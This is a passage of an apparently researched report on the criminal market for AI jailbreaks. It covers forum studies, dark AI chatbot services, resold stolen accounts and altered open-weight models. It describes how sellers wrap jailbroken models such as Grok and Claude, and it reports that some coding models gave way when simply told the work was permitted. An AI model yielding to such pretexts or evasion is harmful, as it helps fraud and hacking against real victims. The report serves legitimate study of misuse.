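The claim is plausible for 2023. The oldest large family of prompts was circulating in January of that year, months before academics analysed it. More recent evidence points against the claim, at least for the best-defended models. None of the 198 items scored above 47 out of 100 on the *PrompTrend* risk scale, and Gasmi and colleagues themselves conclude that severe threats are rare in community forums. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks taken from Anthropic's bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws), British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Experienced red-teamers wrote most of them.

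That selection partly reflects whose work the researchers had access to, and some bounty hunters surely take part in online communities. But a universal jailbreak for a leading model can now cost thousands of dollars to find, and someone who has spent that much has better options than posting it for free. Communities probably remain very good at spreading, adapting and testing simple prompts, but less good at finding new ways past the strongest safeguards.

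Underground communities react quickly to new models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, notes that a Russian-speaking offender announced the news on a dark-web forum the next day. ZeroFox also found people discussing alleged jailbreaks for the new models. These claims may be false, since saying you have broken a famous model attracts attention and buyers whether or not it is true.

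### Where people go after a ban

By 2026 the activity had spread to more platforms. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures told IT Brew that X had become a place for promotion, with posts often linking to Discord and other sites where people develop techniques. He described this as more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data.

Post counts can give a very different impression of which platform matters most. In one October, Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* recorded 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram and only 10,339 on Reddit. The Telegram figure had more than doubled since September, though automated reposting may explain much of the increase. A platform full of advertisements is also not necessarily where people work on prompts. These studies cover different platforms and count different things, so together they cannot establish that users have moved from one platform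 to another.

Movement is easier to see when platforms impose bans. In December 2025, Reddit closed a jailbreaking forum with more than 229,000 members, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site. The forum had grown about seventeen-fold since Shen and colleagues studied it, when it had 13,500 members. Reddit gave no warning and cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. At about the same time, X announced that its terms would forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and GitHub was removing collections of code.

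PiunikaWeb reported that displaced members were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can shut down. The article appeared within hours of the ban and gives no numbers, so it cannot show how many of the 229,000 members moved or gave up. Many had probably stopped visiting long before the ban.

Something similar had happened in 2018, when Reddit closed a forum for deepfake pornography that had nearly 90,000 subscribers. Vice reported that members were already looking for and setting up new places to gather, even though Discord, Twitter and other services had also just banned the material. People also move without being forced to. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and online harm, found that conversations about sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan frequently continue on more private platforms.

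A ban probably affects casual users most. Someone who searches a large public site for a prompt they want once may not bother to seek an invitation to a private group, whereas the few people who refine prompts for months usually know where else to go. The ban also removes a public archive, along with the comments in which users said what had stopped working. Prompts in private groups reach fewer people, but the provider may take longer to discover them, which would give the remaining users more time before a patch.

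## How far have cybercriminals taken these techniques up?

A jailbreak can circulate for months without helping anyone commit a crime. To find out whether offenders use such techniques, researchers have mostly read their posts on underground forums. The most thorough of these studies, by Dupont and colleagues and by Hughes and colleagues, found plenty of interest but much less success. However, both studies cover AI in general, and many offenders who use AI have no safeguard to get around. A chatbot will translate an email or repair a web page for a fraudster as readily as for anyone else, because nothing in the request indicates its purpose. Offenders' use of AI can therefore grow at a different rate from their use of evasion techniques, and this seems to have happened in 2026.

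### A small core of experimenters

Dupont and colleagues asked Flare's search tool, which uses a language model, how people on forums were discussing AI and its malicious uses. It returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The team reviewed a summary of each and kept 163, in which 1,661 people posted 2,264 messages on 21 forums. Four of the forums supplied more than three-quarters of these threads.

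Besides threads about sexual imagery, the team excluded threads about automating cryptocurrency investments, which looked like attempts to cheat other members. They also excluded long lists of free AI tools, some with 500 entries, that didn't indicate how useful the tools were for crime. These exclusions and the check for relevance removed almost 99 per cent of the search results. The remaining threads show how offenders talked about criminal uses of AI when they took the subject seriously, but not how common such conversations were.

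The researchers then labelled the threads by hand, taking most of their 16 labels from Rogers's account of the stages by which a person adopts or rejects an innovation. Of the labels applied, 24.4 per cent concerned the misuse of legitimate AI services, 22.8 per cent the market for malicious AI tools, 17.6 per cent concerns about AI, and 15.2 per cent new criminal uses. The rest covered general curiosity and attempts to learn.

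Jailbreaking accounted for 12.8 per cent of the labels, not of the threads or the hackers, and a thread could have more than one label. All the published percentages are multiples of 0.4, which suggests there were 250 labels, 32 of them for jailbreaking. If so, up to a fifth of the 163 threads discussed it.

In most of these conversations, members explained general principles or offered complete prompts. They also compared models, describing the Chinese model DeepSeek as compliant and Claude as difficult, and one person offered to pay for help with Claude. Dupont and colleagues did not test these opinions. Some members posted academic papers about new jailbreaks and discussed whether criminals could use them. One such paper reached a forum within weeks of its release, which fits the argument by Hughes and colleagues that underground communities take more ideas from outside than they invent.

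Members could have avoided jailbreaks by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Many liked the privacy and looser restrictions, but others warned that a model small enough for a home computer was far slower and less capable than a commercial one. People were willing to struggle with a commercial model's safeguards because they wanted the better model.

The team also rated each thread by the technical expertise its participants showed. In the 39.9 per cent rated low, nobody showed more knowledge than a regular chatbot user would have. In another 28.2 per cent, people could discuss the strengths and faults of particular features and suggest fixes. The remaining 31.9 per cent included people who seemed able to design and build AI systems. One expert can raise the rating of a thread full of beginners, so the figures do not mean that a third of the participants were experts.

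Dupont and colleagues concluded that malicious use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. In Rogers's terms, it had not yet spread beyond a small group of innovators. People disagreed about whether to use mainstream or criminal tools, whether to run models themselves, and what to use them for, though they found scams more promising than malware. But interest was growing. In March 2025 an established forum opened a section on AI after members asked for one, and one supporter wrote, "We are lagging behind, comrades."

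The verdict is a judgement based on the tone and content of the threads, because the team had no count of adopters. It also rests partly on the small number of relevant threads in a very large collection, and the exclusion rules had helped reduce that number.

### What slows adoption down

Diffusion researchers have mostly studied what speeds up adoption. Dupont and colleagues argue that criminologists also need to study the influences that hold an innovation back, which they call "change retardants". Their examples include contradictory information that leaves people unable to decide, rumours that discredit the experts, fear of arrest or betrayal, and widely known failures. An untested tool may also conflict with security habits that offenders already trust.

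In the forum threads, members warned each other that AI companies record conversations and cooperate with the police. They suspected that sellers of criminal chatbots might steal their customers' data, or that the services were traps. Others complained that AI-written posts were lowering the quality of the forums, or dismissed AI as a crutch for people without talent.

How much any of this slowed adoption is unknown. Dupont and colleagues proposed the concept as a direction for research and did not measure its effect. Some of the warnings may even have helped adoption, since the people who gave them also advised others on how to use chatbots anonymously. Forum posts seldom show whether the writer's worries outweighed the expected gains and kept them from using the tools.

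Patches probably also make forum members warier of the jailbreaks others share. A member who recommends a jailbreak that fails two days later loses some credibility, and people who wasted time on it may be slower to try the next one. The police could also create such doubts deliberately, but this raises separate questions about intervening in forums.

### Frustration with jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues had a much larger collection and a longer period to study. They searched CrimeBB for the names of AI products and for general words such as "AI", "model" and "prompt". Of the threads they found, 97,895 had started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. They chose threads for close reading in three ways:

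- They drew 300 at random, spread across forums and over time.
- They drew another 300 from the different topics that a statistical model had identified.
- They took all 2,603 that a language model had classified as being about AI-assisted coding or about changes in how people worked.

This produced 3,203 threads, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions. The University of Edinburgh, where a member of the team works, announced the results as an analysis of "a dataset of 100 million posts", which is roughly the size of the whole database. Most of those posts have nothing to do with AI.

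The language model put the other 97.3 per cent of the threads in a category called "other". It was sorting threads by what they said about AI-assisted coding, so "other" could include threads about jailbreaks, generated images or resold accounts. A search for "model" or "prompt" also brings in threads that are not about AI. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the discussion, let alone how many of the hackers, had nothing to do with AI.

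The classifier was also unreliable. When the researchers read the threads it had selected, they found that about a fifth were irrelevant and that its more detailed labels were almost always wrong. They do not estimate how many relevant threads it missed. The samples from the other two methods included common uses of AI that were absent from the classifier's selection. The 600 threads in those samples are therefore a better guide to ordinary activity than the classifier's 2,603.

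In the threads, members reported some early success with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and soon failed. Many turned to well-known jailbreaks for open-weight models, where patches could not block them, and accepted that these models were slower and weaker.

Forum members asked for jailbreaks and passed them on, but Hughes and colleagues saw little of the joint work on prompts that is common among hobbyists who make AI images or music. Some members described jailbreaking as social engineering, the old hacking skill of manipulating people into giving up secrets. This description may make jailbreaking easier to accept in a community that looks down on shortcuts, because it presents using a copied prompt as a skill.

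AI caught on more widely in schemes that earn a little money from a large volume of content. People used it to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, write e-books, and keep up conversations in romance scams. Much of this needs no jailbreak, since each request looks harmless. Programmers also used chatbots for routine code where they would once have searched the web. Safeguards that block malware requests hardly affect either group.

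### How much friction do safeguards add?

Hughes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safeguards are useful even when people can get past them. A jailbreak that stops working after a few days can be enough for someone with a single request, but someone who wants to automate a fraud needs a method that lasts long enough to be worth building on. If the method keeps failing, the business may never grow large enough to be worth running.

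As further evidence, Hughes and colleagues point to people who sell AI-made sexualised images of real women. Customers would have little reason to pay if any popular image generator produced such pictures on request. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these sellers' prices to see how well safeguards are holding. Rising prices would be a good sign, although competition between sellers or cheaper computing could push prices down even while safeguards improved.

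The argument is fairly convincing, but the evidence is indirect. It consists mainly of complaints, and people whose jailbreaks work have less reason to post about them. Hughes and colleagues also had no similar community to compare against whose members faced weaker safeguards. They could show that users found the safeguards a nuisance, but not how many crimes the safeguards prevented.

### The change in early 2026

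The team later extended the study to 10 July 2026 and found that much had changed. From January, forum members took up Claude in large numbers as a programming assistant, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Most used it for the ordinary code that any online business needs. Beginners complained that they could not get useful results, and others had programs they could no longer maintain. Some finished their projects but could not sell them.

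Jailbreaking was still a major concern, and the methods had become more elaborate. Some now combined several models, as Bitsight also reported. More people were discussing banks of mobile phones and borrowed home internet connections, which they used to get around limits on devices and accounts. Hughes and colleagues also saw more scams in which sellers offered access to Claude they did not have.

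The sample for this later period could easily have made the move to coding assistants look bigger than it was. The classifier selected 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and they had already found that it favoured long discussions of coding. However, the number of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, and that count does not depend on the classifier. The change is probably real, but the sample cannot show how many members it involved.

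### What each study could see

| | Dupont and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to July 2025 | November 2022 to July 2026 |
| Forums | 21, from beginners' sites to closed ones | only those open to anyone |
| Threads read closely | 163 | 3,203, then 575 for the extension |
| Not covered | sexual imagery, cryptocurrency investment schemes, lists of tools | closed forums and private groups |
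| Overall finding | experiments by a small core | wide use of AI by 2026, but little disruption |

Both teams found that offenders would rather get around the safeguards of a mainstream model than rely on one built for crime. Both also found that AI showed more promise for scams than for malware, and both found a great deal of scepticism. Their agreement carries some weight because Dupont and colleagues included closed forums, which Hughes and colleagues could not see.

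The studies' findings may differ partly because of what they left out. Hughes and colleagues found some of the clearest uses of AI in get-rich-quick schemes and in the production of sexual images for harassment. Dupont and colleagues removed threads on these topics, or closely related ones, before concluding that adoption was still experimental. Their conclusion may therefore be right for hacking but underestimate adoption across cybercrime as a whole.

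This assessment also describes the first half of 2025, when forum members complained that AI wrote unreliable code. Developers have since replaced those models. Neither team studied Telegram or Discord, where people share many prompts and sell a lot of access. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may have moved there and that the forums may be losing importance.

### Counting mentions

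Security companies often report much more dramatic numbers for the same activity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%*, the threat-intelligence company KELA found that discussions of jailbreaking rose by 52 per cent in 2024 and mentions of malicious AI tools and tactics by 219 per cent. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, saw discussion of criminal chatbots decline from early 2024. Both may be correct about the sites they monitored, but if so, neither trend describes cybercriminals in general.

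A rise in discussion of jailbreaks doesn't necessarily mean that more people are using them. Discussion can even rise because jailbreaks are failing, since someone whose prompt has just stopped working will go back to the forum to ask for another. It can also fall when a technique works. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then steadily declined, probably because people had worked out how to do it and no longer needed advice.

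A count also gives the same weight to an advertisement, a complaint, a copied news story and a question from an undercover analyst. It includes advertisements for products that do not work or do not exist. KELA itself reported that criminals were selling each other fake versions of malicious AI tools.

Percentage increases are especially misleading when the starting number is small. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that the security company Halcyon found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools in December and 1,486 in February, an increase of more than 3,800 per cent. If there had been 150 posts in December and the same number in February, the increase would have been about 890 per cent. As with Flashpoint's counts, automated posting on Telegram may explain part of the increase Halcyon found.

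*Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, published by the security company Sophos in November 2023, examined four prominent forums. Two of them had fewer than 100 posts about AI, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. The researchers found many jailbreaks but little sign that offenders were inventing their own. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* described a slight shift and continuing scepticism.

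Academic keyword searches have the same problem when read as measures of use. Hughes and colleagues' collection of threads grew by about 77,000 when they extended it by seven months, nearly as many as in the previous three years. But the search words were very broad, and the researchers do not treat the total as a measure of adoption.

Dupont and colleagues accuse parts of the security industry of using fear to sell products. They also mention a 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, which claimed that AI was involved in 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. Security professionals later discredited that claim. Security companies' observations can still be accurate despite their commercial interest. These companies see places that academics cannot reach, though their examples are often more informative than their percentages.

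In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggested that a better measure would be the share of all criminal products on sale that sellers claim use AI. This would at least allow for changes in the size of the market. Sellers have good reason to advertise AI, so these claims should be easy to find. But he added that "advertising does not mean adoption", and recommended also tracking how many scams victims report and how coordinated the scams appear to be.

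Some companies don't distinguish between criminals discussing or advertising AI tools and criminals using them. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes criminal use as "operational" based on what the company's researchers saw on forums and other criminal channels. Sophos's AI security report (2026) states that AI-assisted social engineering has moved from experimental to operational, citing advertisements for voice bots and invented romantic partners. The conclusion may well be right, but an advertisement shows only that someone hopes to sell the product.

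### Would capable offenders keep quiet?

The most serious objection to the forum studies is that the most skilled offenders may be using AI successfully without posting about it. Dupont and colleagues recognise that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, which would leave mostly common knowledge and failed experiments on the forums.

Hughes and colleagues reply that success would still leave traces, because when earlier techniques worked, other people soon began selling tools, guides and services based on them. If AI had transformed hacking, they would expect a similar secondary market, but up to the end of 2025 they found no serious tools for sale that made meaningful use of language models. They also point out that anyone who could show a reliable method would gain a great deal of prestige.

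The lack of a market is good evidence against the idea that large numbers of people were quietly succeeding. It is weaker evidence against a small group that had started recently, because a profitable method may stay private for a long time before anyone sells it. There may also be no market because nobody needs one. Hughes and colleagues describe community members who asked for automated tools and were told to use the mainstream companies' products, which could already do much of the job. An offender with a Claude subscription may only need to buy a way past Claude's safeguards from other criminals.

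By 2026, something like a market for AI skills and tools was beginning to appear. In June, Sophos' *AI in the underground* reported that more people had been looking to hire or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers, since the start of the year. Sellers were offering access to several mainstream models and a range of tools with AI in the description. Sophos had not tested the tools, and at least one seller advertised an established hacking product as new because it could now connect to Claude.

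In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that an autonomous hacking tool was for sale on criminal forums. It ran on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a hosted model at the account holder's expense. Bitsight, which supplied the information, also counted a 67 per cent rise in talk about AI agents. The tool is better evidence than the percentage because it is the kind of product that Hughes and colleagues had expected to see if AI were changing hacking. One product does not show that the market has been transformed, but their argument from the absence of such products is weaker than it was in 2025.

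### Evidence from outside the forums

Records from offenders' own computers provide more direct evidence than forum posts. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes records of AI use that Talos, the research group of the technology company Cisco, collected from people it identified as malicious. The records came from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The users had exposed them online by mistake, according to *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026). These people were not trying to impress a forum or sell anything, so their records avoid one of the main problems with forum evidence.

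The records match both academic studies on skill, with experienced users building sophisticated tools and beginners producing working programs they could not improve. A beginner's program can still do damage. Axios describes a person, judged by Talos to be a novice or intermediate programmer, who used AI to turn public information about a software flaw into an automated system for stealing login details. The system scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54 of them.

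The records contradict the more optimistic reading of the forums on safeguards. Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks, because most people did not need them. When a model did not comply at first, simply telling it that the work was permitted was usually enough. One person who met a firm refusal finished the job with a model that had no safeguards. Another met resistance only after the model had helped build the attack tool.

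The sources may disagree partly because the people they describe were asking for different things. Talos studied users of coding tools, and much of their work resembled legitimate security testing. Some were looking for flaws that companies pay outsiders to report, so a model that helped them was not always making a mistake. The forum members who complained about jailbreaks may have been asking for things no honest customer would request. Talos also gives no figures for how often models refused, and its sample consists of people who carelessly left their records exposed.

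Investigations of victims' networks provide another independent check on criminals' use of AI. Sophos reviewed its incident work for the year to June 2026 and found 86 cases that its staff had marked as involving AI. It confirmed only 34 of them, and in nearly all of those, the attackers had disguised malware as popular AI software. The review probably missed many other cases, which weakens its support for the sceptics. Investigators can recognise a fake copy of ChatGPT, but a well-written email or a piece of code may carry no sign that AI helped to produce it.

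A few skilled attackers have moved beyond experiments. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026) describes one who ran 12 AI agents inside a victim's network. Within days, the agents wrote and tested 80 modules for exploiting flaws and 70 ways of avoiding detection. Sophos concluded that AI's main immediate effect on cybercrime was to speed it up, and that attackers were not using it to invent new kinds of attack.

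Other reports from the second half of the period describe a similar pattern among more ordinary offenders. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found most of them trying to get more out of existing models, which is cheaper and more reliable than building their own. Sandle (2026), in *AI-as-a-service*, reported at the end of October that criminals were sharing prompts, tools and access to expand familiar kinds of fraud. Supposedly unrestricted chatbots are also still on the market, and Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes one offered by subscription.

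Cybercriminals' use of AI has therefore moved beyond "experimental curiosity", at least for programming and scams. It is harder to say how many of them use evasion techniques. The forums overrepresent people whose jailbreaks have failed, and the Talos records overrepresent people who kept going. Neither source includes people who gave up after one refusal, the group on whom safeguards are most likely to have worked.

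## How is evasion turned into a service for sale?

Someone who wants forbidden help from a model can pay a more skilled person to get it, without having to find a jailbreak or even know which model is answering. The usual product is a dark AI service, a chatbot sold to offenders as having no restrictions. The seller picks a model, finds a way past any safeguards it has, and puts a chat window in front of it. If a patch stops the method, the seller looks for another, and the customers may never notice.

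When people share a jailbreak prompt, everyone who uses it knows what it says and can post, change or report it. Customers of a service have only a login, so more people can use the method without learning it. Anyone watching the forums for new jailbreaks will find only an advertisement for the service.

A seller's customers all lose access at once if the AI provider closes the seller's account or retires the model. But a seller with paying customers has more reason than a hobbyist to restore access quickly. A patch may therefore end the service or interrupt it for an afternoon, depending on how easily the seller can switch to another method, account or model.

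### What sellers offered in 2023

The most detailed study of this market is *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), titled with their name for malicious applications built on language models. They examined 212 of these applications, but only 14 were services advertised underground. To find those services, they collected 13,353 listings from nine illicit markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4, checked them by hand, and kept 25, posted by 11 sellers.

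The other 198 were publicly available chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary platforms where users can build a chatbot by choosing a model and writing instructions for it. The team searched the platforms by keyword, used a classifier to flag 571 chatbots with suspicious descriptions, and asked each for malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of its three answers to a request was usable. That is a low bar, because an unmodified model might also have given a usable answer one time in three.

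The team traced the 198 public chatbots and seven of the 14 services to just eight models. Four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and the other two were altered open-weight models. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the public chatbots. For some services, the team found the model's name in the source code or network traffic. For three others, they trained a classifier to recognise a model by its answers, with precision and recall of 87 per cent.

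The researchers also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, nearly all from the public chatbots. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT did not need a jailbreak because they passed requests to two older OpenAI models that answered without one. Their customers were paying a middleman for access that OpenAI sold openly. The hidden instructions in another service, EscapeGPT, resembled a prompt that anyone could copy from a public collection site.

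The team obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. It made ten payments in total, but received nothing for the three that went to WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, so the most famous names in the market are missing from the test results. Another seller became suspicious of the team's questions and refused the sale.

Lin and colleagues sent each of the nine services 31 requests, three times each. The table shows the share of answers that passed every check. Code had to compile and get past a malware scanner, emails had to be readable and pass a spam filter, and web pages had to run in a browser without a scanner flagging them.

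| Service | Behind it | Price | Malicious code | Phishing emails | Phishing pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | $0.78 for 50 messages | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | $10 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | a jailbreak prompt | 10 forum tokens | 22% | 0% | 13% |
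| FreedomGPT | an altered Llama 2 | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | a jailbreak prompt | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

The email and web-page figures are based on only about 15 answers per service, so small differences mean little. The differences in code are harder to dismiss. Three services used GPT-3.5, and their success rates ranged from 5 to 67 per cent, which suggests that the seller's skill mattered as well as the model. More expensive services were not reliably better.

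Passing these checks did not make the output effective. The team asked for programs to attack two known flaws in a call-centre system, and 22 of the 50 they received compiled. None of them worked, and more than a third only printed a description of the flaw. Some of the code did succeed against a deliberately vulnerable training site. In a survey with 83 valid responses, respondents recognised 78 per cent of the services' phishing emails, but only 69 per cent of those that criminals had written before GPT-3.5 existed.

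Lin and colleagues also looked for the services' output in real attacks by comparing it with malware reports, 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages. They found no match. Since a model can write a different email each time, this search would have missed most real use.

By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the two older models on 4 January, and two because their websites had closed. The retirement is the clearest example of one decision by a provider cutting off all of a service's customers, although OpenAI was withdrawing old products and not pursuing criminals. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so a count of listings would have shown almost no change.

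### WormGPT

WormGPT, the service that made this market famous, went on sale in July 2023 for €109 a month. Lin and colleagues found two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses and counted 84 payments to them between 20 July and 12 September, totalling $28,325. The seller may have had other addresses, but these payments suggest dozens of customers rather than thousands. The research team paid for the service but received nothing, and others on the forums had the same complaint.

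WormGPT's seller blamed media pressure for closing the project. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market overview by the security company Rapid7, dates the closure to August, so some people apparently kept paying for weeks afterwards. The online shop was still open in June 2024.

The WormGPT name has lasted much longer than the original product. According to Rapid7, later services using the name share no code with the original and are often thin layers over commercial models such as Grok. A report that WormGPT is "back" is therefore weak evidence that anyone has revived the original service or its methods.

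### Newer services

Kriminal is a recent example of a seller renting a mainstream model. In August 2026, ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, published an analysis of the code that the service's website sends to visitors' browsers. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that xAI's model Grok handled most requests, while models from Mistral and Meta handled specialist tasks. The code also listed Claude but did not show how the operators obtained it. Kriminal added the same jailbreak to every request, although its operators had advertised it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

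Subscriptions cost from $12.99 to $99 a month. The operators claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight per user. Even if both figures are true, most users were probably trying the service out rather than running a business on it.

ThreatDown argues that Kriminal would be hard to shut down because it relies on about a dozen legitimate suppliers. Its payment company, for example, cannot see what customers ask, and the company that protects its website cannot see what the payments are for. This is a good reason to expect the website to survive, but the supply of answers looks more fragile. The main model's provider receives the requests, and a filter can relatively easily recognise text that is repeated in every one. The operators could respond by changing the text or moving to another model. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a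 jailbreak* (2026) notes that the service breaks Grok's terms, but found no public statement on whether its suppliers had acted against the accounts behind it.

The seller of Luciferus offered customers a way to avoid this dependence. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes the advertisement, which Sophos found on 24 August 2026. The seller claimed to have built a 120-billion-parameter model and charged $35 to $75 a month, though the service's own website listed lower prices. Sophos suspected, with low confidence, that the model was a version of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

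When Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer, it supplied source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so the test does not show whether it worked. If Luciferus does run on an open-weight model, no provider can patch it from outside, but customers would still lose access if the seller disappeared or somebody shut down the servers.

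*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes two posts by a developer known as Trim on a Russian-language crime forum. On 13 March 2026, Trim, who was new to the forum, published a free, detailed tutorial on getting past Claude's safeguards and openly described it as a way to earn trust. On 21 June, Trim announced an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, built around a newer version of Claude.

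Trim gave the techniques away before selling a product, whereas most illicit methods probably start as secrets and become free once they have lost their value. Trim could do this because the product was a working tool that customers did not have to assemble or maintain. The tutorial also served as advertising. Other members could use the techniques without becoming customers, and one replied with technical details confirming that the methods worked.

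Calling the tool "commercial" may be premature. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help make money from it. Maor names no paying customers and describes no independent test. The product included 14 scanning components besides the AI models, and most of those named were established programs, so it is hard to tell how much the evasion techniques contributed.

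Maor emphasizes Trim's use of leaked instructions from Claude Fable 5, which he calls the main mechanism for telling the model what it must not do. That probably overstates their importance, because a hosted model also has safety training and separate filters, which remain when someone copies its instructions.

### Inside a leaked service

Outsiders usually have to rely on sellers for customer numbers, but a leak let researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University check the source code of one service. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a newspaper report from 1 December.

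The service ran on an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral, which based its answers on publicly available cybersecurity articles. The operators instructed the model to pose as an AI without restrictions. They advertised automatic network scanning and the creation of viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed.

About 200 of the 4,000 registered users paid, which would not be unusual for a legitimate website with a free version. The other 3,800 may have been curious, disappointed, unable to pay, or researchers themselves. Counting registrations would have overstated the paying audience twentyfold, and even the payments do not show that anyone received help with a crime.

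### Stolen and resold accounts

Every service that relies on a hosted model needs accounts, and stolen access is cheaper and harder to trace than accounts of its own. Trim's tutorial directed readers to a reseller offering access to Claude for $4. Rapid7 reports that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services are still the default at the cheap end of the market. ReliaQuest also found discounted premium accounts on sale alongside jailbreaks and dark AI subscriptions.

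Attackers use automated programs to find exposed AI services. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. A single program can send thousands of requests, so the total reflects how intensively attackers search rather than how many there are.

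Storm-2139, the network that sold access to Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models, is the best-documented case of resale. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four of them in February 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and supplied access at different prices; and users, who made images with them. An informant claimed in an email to Microsoft's lawyers that a single relay for customers' requests had more than 3,500 users. The informant may have been a member trying to shift the blame, so this number is only an allegation.

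The court documents describe far fewer customers, but more precisely. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, and it describes seven end users. Four made abusive sexual images of celebrities. The other three had used the stolen access but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, and may have wanted only to get an expensive service for less or for free. A count of a reseller's customers therefore includes people who never needed a way past the model's refusals.

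A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. After the case became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were and wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse one another. Some also published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft presents this reaction as proof of a powerful deterrent. The reaction shows that members were frightened and that trust between them had broken down, but Microsoft gives no figures for how many customers stopped or switched suppliers. According to the complaint, some providers also had tools for reaching other companies' models, so losing access to Microsoft's would not necessarily have put them out of business.

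### Fraud on offenders, or help for the unskilled?

Many of these services look like a way for offenders to cheat other offenders, so forum members' distrust of criminal chatbots seems well founded. Researchers paid for three services and received nothing, some of the leaked service's features were made up, and Kriminal's operators lied about what they were selling. Xanthorox, another heavily publicised service, was promoted with a screen recording that Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes as an advertising stunt.

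Other services do work. Most of the nine that Lin's team tested produced some usable malicious code, and Luciferus answered a direct request for malware. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* reports that another dark AI service produced output good enough for malicious use in practice, although the service's author had announced that it was based on a version of ChatGPT. The images in the Storm-2139 case are stronger evidence than these tests because they show customers using resold access to do harm.

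A seller who presents Grok as an original criminal model is deceiving customers, but they still get answers from Grok. The risk of misuse depends on whether the service gives people help they could not easily have obtained alone. A stolen account bundled with a working jailbreak can provide such help, but whatever the seller calls it, an open-weight model that repeats public articles adds much less.

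Most of the branded chatbots are probably fraudulent, at least in their advertising. Resold access to mainstream models is more clearly a working channel, because the product is real and buyers can check it within minutes. Its size is unknown. The few counts of paying customers are small, with 84 payments to WormGPT's known addresses and about 200 buyers at the leaked service, but both services may have disappointed buyers and driven them away.

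Services that rent today's models may be more capable than the poor results from 2023 suggest. The tools Lin's team tested could not attack a specific known flaw, largely because the models behind them were weak. A seller whose service runs on a hosted model can offer customers a much more capable one as soon as the provider releases it, if the seller can still get past its safeguards.

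## How do fine-tuning recipes and altered models spread?

A dark AI service stops working when its seller disappears or a provider closes the account behind it. Someone who has downloaded an altered open-weight model depends on neither. The model runs offline, the original developer cannot patch it, and the user can share exact copies without understanding how the safety training was removed.

The finished model therefore spreads separately from the recipe, which is the training examples, code and instructions needed to make it. Recipes matter to a fairly small number of makers, while most other people only want the model.

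### A few recipes and many makers

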